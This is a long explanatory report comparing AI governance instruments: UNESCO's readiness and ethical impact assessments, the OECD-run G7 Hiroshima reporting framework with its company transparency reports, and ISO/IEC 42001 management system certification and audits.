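Suppose that 400 of the 20,000 test claims were fraudulent and that the software caught 300 of them. It also flagged 784 of the 19,600 honest claims. The share of flagged claimants who had done nothing wrong is then

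$$\frac{784}{300 + 784} \approx 72\%.$$

At the same rates, the ministry would flag about 7,840 honest claims a year. Under "bad effects", the team might write that an honest family loses its payments during an investigation and falls behind on rent. It could rate the gravity as "serious", because the harm is temporary, and the chance of recovery as "low", the rating UNESCO's guide gives economic loss. With so many false flags, the likelihood would be "very high" unless payments continued until the caseworker finished the investigation. The team could make continued payments a condition of the contract and commit to stopping the system if, after six months, it still falsely flagged migrants' claims at more than twice the rate of other claims.

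The form does not oblige the ministry to do so. UNESCO supplies no rule for turning the ratings into a decision, and acknowledges that severity depends partly on the team's judgement. The ministry could truthfully record the 9% and buy the software anyway. It could also leave the testing question blank, with no consequence unless national law or the tender rules made an answer compulsory.

The checking is weak too. In ISO/IEC terms, the ministry's examination of the supplier's product is a second-party assessment, but the ministry's account of its own safeguards is first-party. The form includes a question about whether outside auditors will review the system, but "no" is an acceptable answer. UNESCO encourages governments to publish completed assessments. For the housing software, publication might be the strongest safeguard, because the migrants' association could then ask the ministry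 to defend the 9%.

### Two country reports

India's assessment is among the larger ones. UNESCO and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched the report on 16 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to UNESCO (2026), the work took eighteen months and involved more than 600 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, in five consultations across four cities. Ikigai Law, a law firm that carried out the assessment with UNESCO and the ministry, puts the number at more than 650 in *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026). The last meeting drew over 200 experts, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Many people had a chance to speak, but these figures do not show whose comments changed the report.

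UNESCO's report finds that India has 16% of the world's AI talent and that inventors there have filed more than 86,000 AI patents since 2010. The country has also made progress with AI in its many languages. Telecomlive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India's AI readiness* reports that India's rules are a still-evolving patchwork of general laws, standards for particular sectors and voluntary guidelines. Smaller cities have yet to benefit fully from government schemes that provide computing power, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness*. UNESCO's report also warns that AI could widen inequality, particularly among workers in the informal economy.

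UNESCO makes eight recommendations to India, including that it review its laws for gaps, write guidelines that help developers and deployers apply ethical principles, improve co-ordination between the central government and the states, and build public trust through better procurement. Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform* describes a further proposal for a national platform to identify jobs at risk and guide workers towards new ones. The eighteen-month assessment already had a legal dimension, but its questionnaire mostly records which laws exist and what they contain. Finding out where those laws fail is a bigger job, which is left to the recommended review.

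The report assigns its recommendations to particular institutions, which should make it easier to see later who acted. At the launch, the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said only that the report would help inform India's AI policy. Accounts of the launch mention no law, budget or new body resulting from the report. Some of what the report relies on already existed, including the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that partnered with UNESCO on the work. If India expands that programme, it will be hard to tell how much UNESCO's advice contributed.

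Assessment and policy match more closely in El Salvador. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that UNESCO worked there with the National Artificial Intelligence Agency. The assessment lists the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws as strengths and describes the use of AI in health diagnostics and legal processes. Alongside the findings, the authorities set out priorities that also appear in the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026: more equal access to technology, more students in science and engineering, and benefits for rural as well as urban areas.

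That makes the strategy the best candidate for a traceable effect, but the evidence is limited. The government helped produce both documents, so it may have put its existing plans into each. The assessment cannot have led to the agency's creation, because the agency took part in it. Digital Watch also presents El Salvador as a regional leader in AI readiness, the kind of comparison UNESCO hoped to avoid.

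### How many countries, and with what effect

In November 2025 UNESCO (2025) told a United Nations commission that the readiness assessment was under way in more than 70 countries. That figure includes unfinished assessments, and UNESCO did not say how many countries had completed a report. Bangladesh has completed one, the *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), which the United Nations Development Programme posted the same month. The impact assessment, the tool for projects, is less advanced. UNESCO described a pilot of both tools in 18 countries, funded by the European Commission, but gave no results from a completed impact assessment.

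UNESCO supports the value of the country reports mainly by citing their findings. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44% in towns. Chile's ministries lacked clear co-ordination on data, and the country had no policy on AI and the environment. In South Africa, 15% of the population had basic computer skills, compared with a world average of about 44%. Such findings can help a government decide where to spend money, but many of the numbers were available before the assessment. For evaluation, UNESCO mentions peer review of the reports at its 2025 forum and repeated reviews of the assessment process. Neither would show whether a report led to better laws or reduced harm to people.

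### Institutions or systems first

A readiness report measures a country's institutions, not the safety of the AI systems used there. The questionnaire includes a question on whether the country's health policy mentions AI, but none on whether the diagnostic software in its hospitals works. A country could do well on every dimension even if no one had tested any AI system in use there. Assessments occasionally find faults in the technology, though the questionnaire does not require assessors to look for them. In Senegal, for example, UNESCO reports that farming and environmental models trained only on data from French-speaking cities failed in rural areas and in local languages.

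UNESCO would reply that institutions have to come first. A test report is of little use in a country where no official has the power to demand it or the training to read it, and a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit needs somewhere to appeal. This argument is convincing for the legal questions, especially those on whether courts and regulators can obtain information about a system, but less so for the questions on patents, high-tech exports and computing skills. Those mostly reflect a country's capacity to build and sell AI, and a country can score well on them without having a competent regulator.

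A government can ask for safety evidence before it has finished building institutions. A ministry without an AI regulator can refuse to buy software until the supplier provides test results, and it can take its questions from UNESCO's form. It might need outside help to judge the answers. UNESCO is setting up a network of experts that could provide some, but its plan leaves the project tool until the final workshop of the country assessment. Starting with one risky purchase, such as the housing software, would test the institutions and the system at the same time.

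### The American withdrawal

The United States was outside UNESCO when the member states adopted the Recommendation. It had left during Donald Trump's first term and did not return until Joe Biden's presidency, after a five-year absence, according to Africanews' *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025). On 22 July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again. It remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

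The US withdrawal from UNESCO changes little in law, because the Recommendation was voluntary for every country. The United States will no longer have to report on how it has applied the Recommendation, and it will lose its vote on any revision. Experts cited by Axios expect China to gain influence in the United Nations system. The loss of US government funding is a smaller risk to the country assessments than it might seem, because the funders that UNESCO named in 2025 were Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American charity. American developers will still have to answer UNESCO's questions if a ministry in another country includes them in a tender.

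## The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework: voluntary company reports published by the OECD

While UNESCO designed its tools for governments and public buyers, the G7 asked the companies that build AI to publish an account of how they manage its risks. G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on its capabilities and limitations, sharing information about incidents, helping users recognise AI-generated content and contributing to technical standards.

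At first, nobody outside the companies could tell which of them were following the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to monitoring this and gave the OECD the job of working out how. The OECD drafted a questionnaire, which 20 organisations from ten countries tested between July and September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The final version opened for submissions on 7 February 2025.

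*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape the framework, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The companies therefore influenced the questions they would be asked. But fewer than half of the 17 had filed a report by late November 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. Meta and Mistral AI were among those that had not.

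### From submission to publication

The original questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, transparency, governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most answers are free text of any length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* gives a completion time of about three to four hours.

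OpenAI, an American company, filed its report in mid-April 2025, at the deadline for the first round. To be eligible, organisations must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation. This excludes companies based in China, as well as those in some countries that support the Hiroshima process, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

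Under the rules in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's Secretariat then checks that the company is eligible, the answers are complete and the links work. It may ask for unpublished supporting material, but it does not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The OECD published OpenAI's report in full on its website around the end of April, together with those of 18 other organisations. In ISO/IEC terms, OpenAI's report is a first-party declaration. The OECD warns that publication is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. A report also does not count as compliance with any other framework, so it cannot replace the reports that some developers must submit to a European regulator.

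The OECD can remove an organisation from its page of participants if more than a year passes without a new report, or if the organisation has acted inconsistently with what it reported. Removal on the second ground could be a real sanction for a false answer. But since the Secretariat does not investigate, a journalist or a former employee would probably have to find the discrepancy first.

### The first reports

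The number of reports grew from 19 at the start to 24 by late November 2025, and Infosys, an Indian IT company, added a 25th at the end of December. Of the first 24 organisations, nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. France, Italy and the United Kingdom, all G7 members, had none. Eighteen of the organisations were large, with at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees.

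Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions includes Google and Amazon but also Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The shortest report, at 9 pages, came from Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy, and the longest, at 60, came from Microsoft. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, yet its report ran to 43 pages.

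The organisations also interpreted the scope of their reports differently. Thirteen reported on company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and only one focused on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two roles or took another approach.

### Two answers about testing

One question in the first section is about how an organisation tests a model or system to decide whether it is ready to leave development. The question includes the example of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults.

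In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before launching its model GPT-4o. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, and they had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names outside organisations that have tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo.

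Readers learn from the answer that outsiders tested GPT-4o, roughly who they were and how long they had. They could also ask the named organisations to confirm their part. But OpenAI doesn't say in the answer how many attacks succeeded, what it fixed as a result, or which findings would have delayed the launch. For some of this, it refers readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's testing and limitations. The main example was also almost a year old by then. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. These requirements are the closest the report comes to a pass mark, but OpenAI defines the two levels in a separate document.

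Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same. The linked pages may contain more detail than OpenAI's paragraphs, so the short answers don't show that Anthropic tests less than OpenAI. Anthropic also states that its public documentation includes the results of red-teaming.

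A company can rewrite a linked page after its report is published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the kind of page these answers link to, now mentions the company's compliance with California's frontier AI statute, which the governor signed five months after the report came out. Readers who want to know what Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 need an archived copy. Both companies' answers still pass the Secretariat's checks, because the answers are complete and the links only have to work.

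About a third of the 24 organisations relied heavily on links in their reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail in their reports, even though they could give the most, because they prefer to direct readers to documents they already control.

### What three studies found

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published by the OECD in September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports under the questionnaire's seven headings. They relied on the companies' own descriptions and wrote for the OECD, which runs the framework. Ema and colleagues, from three Japanese universities, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 submitters, seven Japanese companies and four American, for 30 to 45 minutes each. In June 2025 they discussed the results at a meeting with government officials, academics and most of the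 interviewees. The interviews show what these companies were trying to do in their reports, but they did not include Anthropic or most of the small organisations.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, conducted interviews and collected 110 survey responses. They deliberately included people who had never filed a report, whom the earlier studies had left out. Because they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, the results do not represent the AI community. Even in this group, about half knew of the framework but not in any detail.

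The OECD's analysis found that large technology firms focus more on risks to society as a whole and use more advanced evaluation methods. Some developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but only some larger firms are testing watermarks and similar technical marks. Companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, which the public doesn't see.

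The OECD (2025) said in its press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports are weak evidence for this. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would let a reader judge whether the programmes work.

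There is somewhat better evidence that writing a report affects a company internally. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants found that the exercise clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams, which is a modest change in practice. Ema and colleagues heard much the same. Some of their interviewees had mostly rearranged public information, while others had to collect new data, and several Japanese companies struggled to co-ordinate the departments involved. Bogen and colleagues asked submitters whether the process had helped change their internal policies, but their study gives no count of the answers.

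### Flexibility against comparability

Open-ended questions let Microsoft and a consultancy with fewer than ten staff fill in the same form. They also make the answers hard to compare, although comparability is one of the framework's stated aims. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers of software that summarises patients' notes. One supplier's report describes a company-wide testing policy, and the other's describes tests on one model, which may not be the model in the software. The hospital cannot tell from these reports which product was tested more thoroughly.

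The reports differ partly because companies write them for different readers. Ema and colleagues identify five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A report for a client's engineers needs technical detail that would put off a student looking for a job. Many interviewees were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give, and some wanted a limit on length. Others valued the vagueness, because a loose definition of "advanced AI systems" could cover new technology and more kinds of organisation.

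The sharpest disagreement is over whether to rank the reports. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at their meeting, some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, participants feared that rankings would penalise honesty, since a company that admitted a weakness could score below one that concealed it. This fear is reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers, but auditing them would make concealment riskier and the objection much weaker.

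Bogen and colleagues point to a drawback of keeping the reports hard to compare. A company with strong practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot distinguish its report from a weaker competitor's, and companies with gaps in their practices have a reason to resist any format that would expose them. The present arrangement may therefore suit the weaker companies best, which is a problem because the scheme is voluntary and needs the stronger ones to keep taking part.

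### Version 2.0

Participants in the first round had asked for structured answers and separate modules for different roles, as the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* records. The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The main changes are these:

| | First version, February 2025 | Version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
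| Questions | 39, mostly open | 31 with follow-ups, many with boxes to tick |
| Role of the organisation | Not requested | Model developer, application developer, deployer or other |
| Testing before release | Describe how you test | Tick the methods used; describe who approves a release and on what evidence |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Controls on agents that plan, act or use tools |
| Other standards | Open question on whether the organisation uses any | Options include ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU code of practice for general-purpose models |
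| Check on the truth of answers | None | None |

The tick boxes in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* let readers count how many developers use independent red-teamers and how many involved a government AI safety institute. The question about approving a release is also better than the old one on testing, because the answer should connect the tests to a decision. But a company that hired two outside testers for an afternoon ticks the same box as one that gave a hundred testers several months.

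Another question in the framework is about when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", a word left undefined in the OECD's safety principle. Companies give their own thresholds or, if they have none, describe how they decide. Their answers could later help a regulator set a common threshold.

Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings, but Version 2.0 has no question about this.

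### Risks without matching safeguards

The new questionnaire also does little to connect each risk with the measures against it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should state which AI risks they face and which mitigations address them. They describe the Hiroshima framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

Their argument rests on a study of public disclosures by 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They took the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900, then collected 539 documents from the companies' websites and annual reports. A language model coded relevant passages against a list of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly stated that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it didn't describe a response.

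Even by this low standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned competitive pressure to neglect safety, which the 272 experts in a related survey judged among the most severe risks.

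A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. The sample also leaves out developers that were not publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers gathered most of the documents before version 2.0 existed. The study still shows how little companies disclose when no one gives them a list of risks to respond to.

Version 2.0 of the form covers risks, tests and safeguards in separate questions. A developer could tick a box for having a threshold on biological weapons, tick another for independent red-teaming, and mention a filter among its safeguards. The reader would not know whether the filter was the safeguard against that risk, or whether the red-teamers had tried to get past it. The form comes closest to linking these answers in an optional prompt about how safeguards increase with a model's capabilities.

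Saeri and colleagues see climate reporting as a precedent for AI reporting. It began with inconsistent voluntary reports, gained a common format and then became compulsory in some countries. They cite research showing that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they were required to disclose them. That result supports compulsory reporting more than it supports a voluntary questionnaire, though the voluntary stage gave regulators a format to build on.

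### The second round

The OECD encouraged organisations to submit reports by 1 September 2026 so that it could include them in its next analysis. It published 31 reports on 2 October. The OECD's list doesn't include submission dates, but it places 16 of these reports in the second quarter and 15 in the third. The third quarter ended after the deadline, so probably between 16 and 31 reports arrived in time. The OECD published four more in November, bringing the total since 2025 to 60 reports from 44 organisations.

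More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to use version 2.0. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's list. Amazon, Capgemini and Mistral AI were among those that did not. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without reporting again, after which the OECD can remove them from its page of participants.

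Participation seems to depend partly on which government is promoting the framework. Japan, which started the process, supplied more of the first reports than any other country. France had none in the first round and ten in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency. Italy and the United Kingdom still had none.

### Traces of EU law

According to the OECD's summary of the first 20 reports, organisations classify risks in ways that align with frameworks such as the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act. Hersey (2025) also noted an emphasis on EU legislation in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex. Only three of the 20 organisations were based in the EU, so European law has evidently reached the people who write AI policies elsewhere.

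This is weaker than a Brussels effect. A company that sells in the EU has to learn the Act's categories for that market anyway, and neither version of the questionnaire has a question on whether the company applies them elsewhere. EU law is also not always the main reference. In its answer on classifying risks, OpenAI says it bases its general approach on NIST and ISO 27001, an information security standard, and cites the EU's data protection law only as an example of regulatory exposure.

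The new boxes will let the OECD count how many companies in Japan, India or Canada use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Finding out whether those companies also follow the code for products they sell only at home will require asking them separately.

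## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

The OECD publishes companies' answers to the G7 questionnaire without checking that they are true. With ISO/IEC 42001, one of the standards companies can tick in version 2.0 of the form, an independent firm can audit the organisation and refuse to certify it. Critics and supporters of the standard disagree mainly over how much people can learn about the AI itself from such an audit.

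### How ISO and the IEC write AI standards

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) traces SC 42 to a resolution that its parent committee on information technology passed in Vladivostok. SC 42 dates from 2017, and ANSI runs its secretariat.

The committee's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Each sends experts, who often work for companies, universities or government agencies. Large companies can most easily spare the staff. According to ISO, 31 countries were full members in December 2020 and 16 were observers. Other organisations can read and comment on the committee's documents but cannot vote. ISO's list of these organisations includes the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation.

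A standard usually starts as a proposal from a national body. Once the members accept it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the text then passes through these stages:

1. **Committee draft:** the members of SC 42 study the text and send comments, and the experts revise it until the committee reaches consensus.
2. **Draft International Standard:** the national bodies vote on the text. It needs the approval of at least 75% of those casting a vote, as ISO (2025) explains in its monthly bulletin.
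3. **Final draft:** the national bodies hold a confirmation vote under the same rule, after which ISO and the IEC publish the standard.

If 40 countries vote, 11 can block a text. The rule therefore favours requirements that countries with very different laws can accept. Countries can agree more easily that a company should record why it released a system than they can agree on how many errors the system may make. This may be one reason ISO/IEC 42001 contains no pass marks.

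### The management cycle

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023) applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. Its clauses have the same numbers and titles as other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already has one of these systems can extend it to AI.

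The clauses form a cycle. In the planning stage, the organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover, adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and sets objectives. It then carries out its plans and keeps records. Next it checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and a review by senior managers. If it finds it has broken a requirement, it must deal with the cause as well as the individual fault.

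Planning includes two assessments. The AI risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives, since ISO/IEC defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might list a lawsuit, a security breach or the loss of a large customer. The AI system impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The same firm would have to consider a qualified applicant whom the software marks down for taking two years off to care for a parent. She may never find out or complain, so the harm to her could cost the firm nothing. The firm has to take the impact assessment into account in its risk assessment, so its planning gives some consideration to her interests.

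ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the method of impact assessment largely to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, offers guidance on when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it and what to record, including the system's intended uses, its data, the people it affects, and foreseeable failures and misuse. It resembles UNESCO's form for public buyers but is for any organisation. Because it contains only guidance and no requirements, organisations cannot be certified against it.

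### Controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that maintains or changes the level of a risk, such as a filter, a training course or a rule that two people must approve a release. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The controls cover policies, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers.

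The organisation does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A, and it can add its own. It works out which controls its risks call for, then compares them with the annex in case it has missed any. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. For example, a firm that buys a finished model and collects no data of its own might leave out a control on acquiring data.

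For a customer, the statement of applicability may be more useful than the certificate, because two certified companies can apply different controls. They can also apply the same control differently. The control on testing, for example, requires an organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to specify criteria, but the organisation chooses those criteria.

### From scope to surveillance

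To get a certificate, the firm with the ranking software would first set the scope, which can be the whole company or one part of it. If it chooses one part, that part counts as "the organization" under the standard, and the people who run it count as "top management". A large company can therefore certify a single division without involving its chief executive.

The firm then runs the system long enough to produce records, carries out an internal audit and hires a certifying firm. In the first stage of the outside audit, the auditors read the documents to check whether the system meets the standard on paper. According to Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, an audit firm's guide for clients, the client then receives a report and has time to fix problems before the second stage.

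In the second stage, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview people, watch them work and collect evidence, which typically takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The table lists documents the auditors would probably ask for, but the contents shown are invented.

| Document | What the firm might show |
|---|---|
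| Scope | The ranking software and the team that builds and maintains it |
| Risk assessment and treatment plan | Wrongful rejection of qualified applicants, rated "high"; a test before every release; a named director who accepts the remaining risk |
| Impact assessment | Likely effects on older applicants and people with career breaks |
| Statement of applicability | 36 controls from Annex A applied, two left out, with reasons |
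| Test and release records | A wrongful rejection rate of 4%, against the firm's own limit of 5%; a signed approval |
| Internal audit report | One update released in March without a signature |
| Corrective action record | The release software now blocks any update that nobody has signed for |
| Minutes of the management review | The director's decision to hire a second tester |

The firm can still be certified despite the unsigned update, because it found the fault and dealt with the cause. If the auditors themselves find a serious breach, called a major nonconformity, the firm must resolve it before the certifier will issue a certificate.

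The certificate normally lasts three years. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, an American software company, runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. Auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit. The auditor Sensiba varies the focus of these audits according to risk and changes to the systems. The company needs another full audit to renew the certificate. A developer can release several models between annual audits, and the auditors may look at the records of only some of them.

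### Rules for the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, mainly because auditors of AI need knowledge that auditors of a factory's quality system may lack. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess the certifiers.

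Its contents include the selection of the audit team, surveillance, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates, according to iTeh Standards, an online seller of standards. One annex covers how long an audit should take, and another works through examples. Clients pay for audit time, so without a common rule, a certifier could win business by offering a quick and superficial audit.

The first certificates predate these rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024. Anthropic (2025) followed in January 2025 with one from Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the American body ANAB. Both certificates were accredited, but no standard for auditing AI management had yet been published.

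The British certifier BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had become the first firm with British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. It already had Dutch accreditation and later obtained American accreditation.

### What one certificate covers

The American cloud company ServiceNow has published the scope of its certificate. The certificate covers the management system that supports "ServiceNow AI", including agents, tools and utilities that use ServiceNow's own models and other developers' models. It applies to ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", in accordance with version 1.0 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

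This scope is fairly broad because it covers AI features across the company's platform, not just one product. It includes how ServiceNow manages features built on other companies' models, but not how those companies trained or tested the models. It does not mention ServiceNow's role as a customer, such as when its staff use AI tools bought from another company. The scope refers to the statement of applicability without listing the controls, so a buyer also needs that document to see which ones ServiceNow left out. It gives no error rates or test results, which the standard does not require a certificate to contain.

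Other certificates have narrower scopes or cover something quite different. The certificate AWS announced in 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock (which gives customers access to AI models), a workplace assistant, a tool for reading documents and a tool for transcribing speech. It did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's service for analysing faces and other images. The 2026 certificate of Auditdata, a Danish company, covers the use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes. A customer could easily mistake it for a certificate covering AI inside the company's products. The certificate also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

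### How many certificates, and who wants them

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are still rare. The training company NovelVista cites an unofficial industry estimate of about 350 certified organisations worldwide in mid-2026. NovelVista sells courses on the standard, so it has an interest in the standard's success. Even if the true number is several times higher, it is far below the 1,611,729 valid ISO 9001 certificates that Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports for the end of 2025. That survey, released in October 2026, covers only accredited certificates and includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, so future estimates should be better.

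Many more organisations express an interest in the standard. BSI found that 26% of organisations report taking steps to align with it. However, BSI sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in the standard's uptake, and "taking steps" could mean as little as reading the standard.

Few organisations hold the certificate, but they include some of the most important companies in AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and attributes the demand to nervous corporate customers who want evidence that an outsider has examined a supplier. Microsoft's supplier assurance programme also requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some firms that provide it with AI systems. There are fewer clear cases of governments requiring the certificate.

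Small suppliers may find the demand hard to meet, because they have to pay for auditors and often consultants. In Europe they may need to pay twice, because the ISO standard does not replace the separate one that the EU ordered for the AI Act, even though European standards bodies have adopted the ISO text as EN ISO/IEC 42001 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2026). CEPA expects companies to adopt the ISO standard for customers around the world and the EU one to comply with European law.

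### Can a certified company release an unsafe model?

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how badly a model may perform, so a firm that meets the standard can release a worse model than a firm that does not. For example, two firms might sell software for ranking job applicants. The first allows its software to reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants. A test finds that it rejects 8%, and the firm releases it anyway, without the approval its own rules require. The second firm sets its limit at 15%, finds a rate of 12%, records the result and obtains the required approval. An auditor checking these records will find a nonconformity at the first firm and none at the second, though the second firm's software rejects a larger share of qualified applicants.

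A good auditor would ask the second firm how it arrived at 15%. The firm has to consider the effects on applicants and any legal requirements, and the auditor could object if it had no reasoning. But the standard gives no number that the auditor could use to overrule a documented argument for 15%.

Defenders of the standard reply that auditors can check repeatable processes, but nobody could write a single pass mark for a hospital's diagnostic tool, a bank's chatbot and a film studio's image generator. They add that a working process should produce a new test whenever the developer updates the model, whereas a certificate for one version would be out of date after the next update. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that rigid laws struggle to keep up with the technology and that standards had given his company structure.

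It is hard to set one pass mark for all AI, which is a good reason for management system standards to exist. Setting one for a specific use, such as ranking applicants, is still possible. But a certificate is not evidence that a model is safe, because a process can run exactly as planned without achieving its purpose. ISO/IEC notes in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An auditor can confirm that a developer has a filter against requests for help with weapons, and that a named engineer maintains it, without finding out how often the filter fails.

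Anthropic described its certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks, with "rigorous testing and monitoring" among its main elements. An outside audit is good evidence that the company has such procedures, but customers who want to know how a particular Claude model performed need the test results.

### Evidence from older standards

Researchers have studied older standards to see whether better management also leads to better results. The closest parallel to AI safety is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, combined records from large certifying firms with official injury data for American workplaces. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so simply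 comparing certified workplaces with others would have overstated the standard's effect. After allowing for this, they estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

Results for ISO 9001, the quality standard, are more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They also became slightly more likely to report no injuries, but the total cost of injuries did not change. For ISO 14001, the environmental standard, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that certified sites cut their pollution more than others, after controlling for past emissions and compliance.

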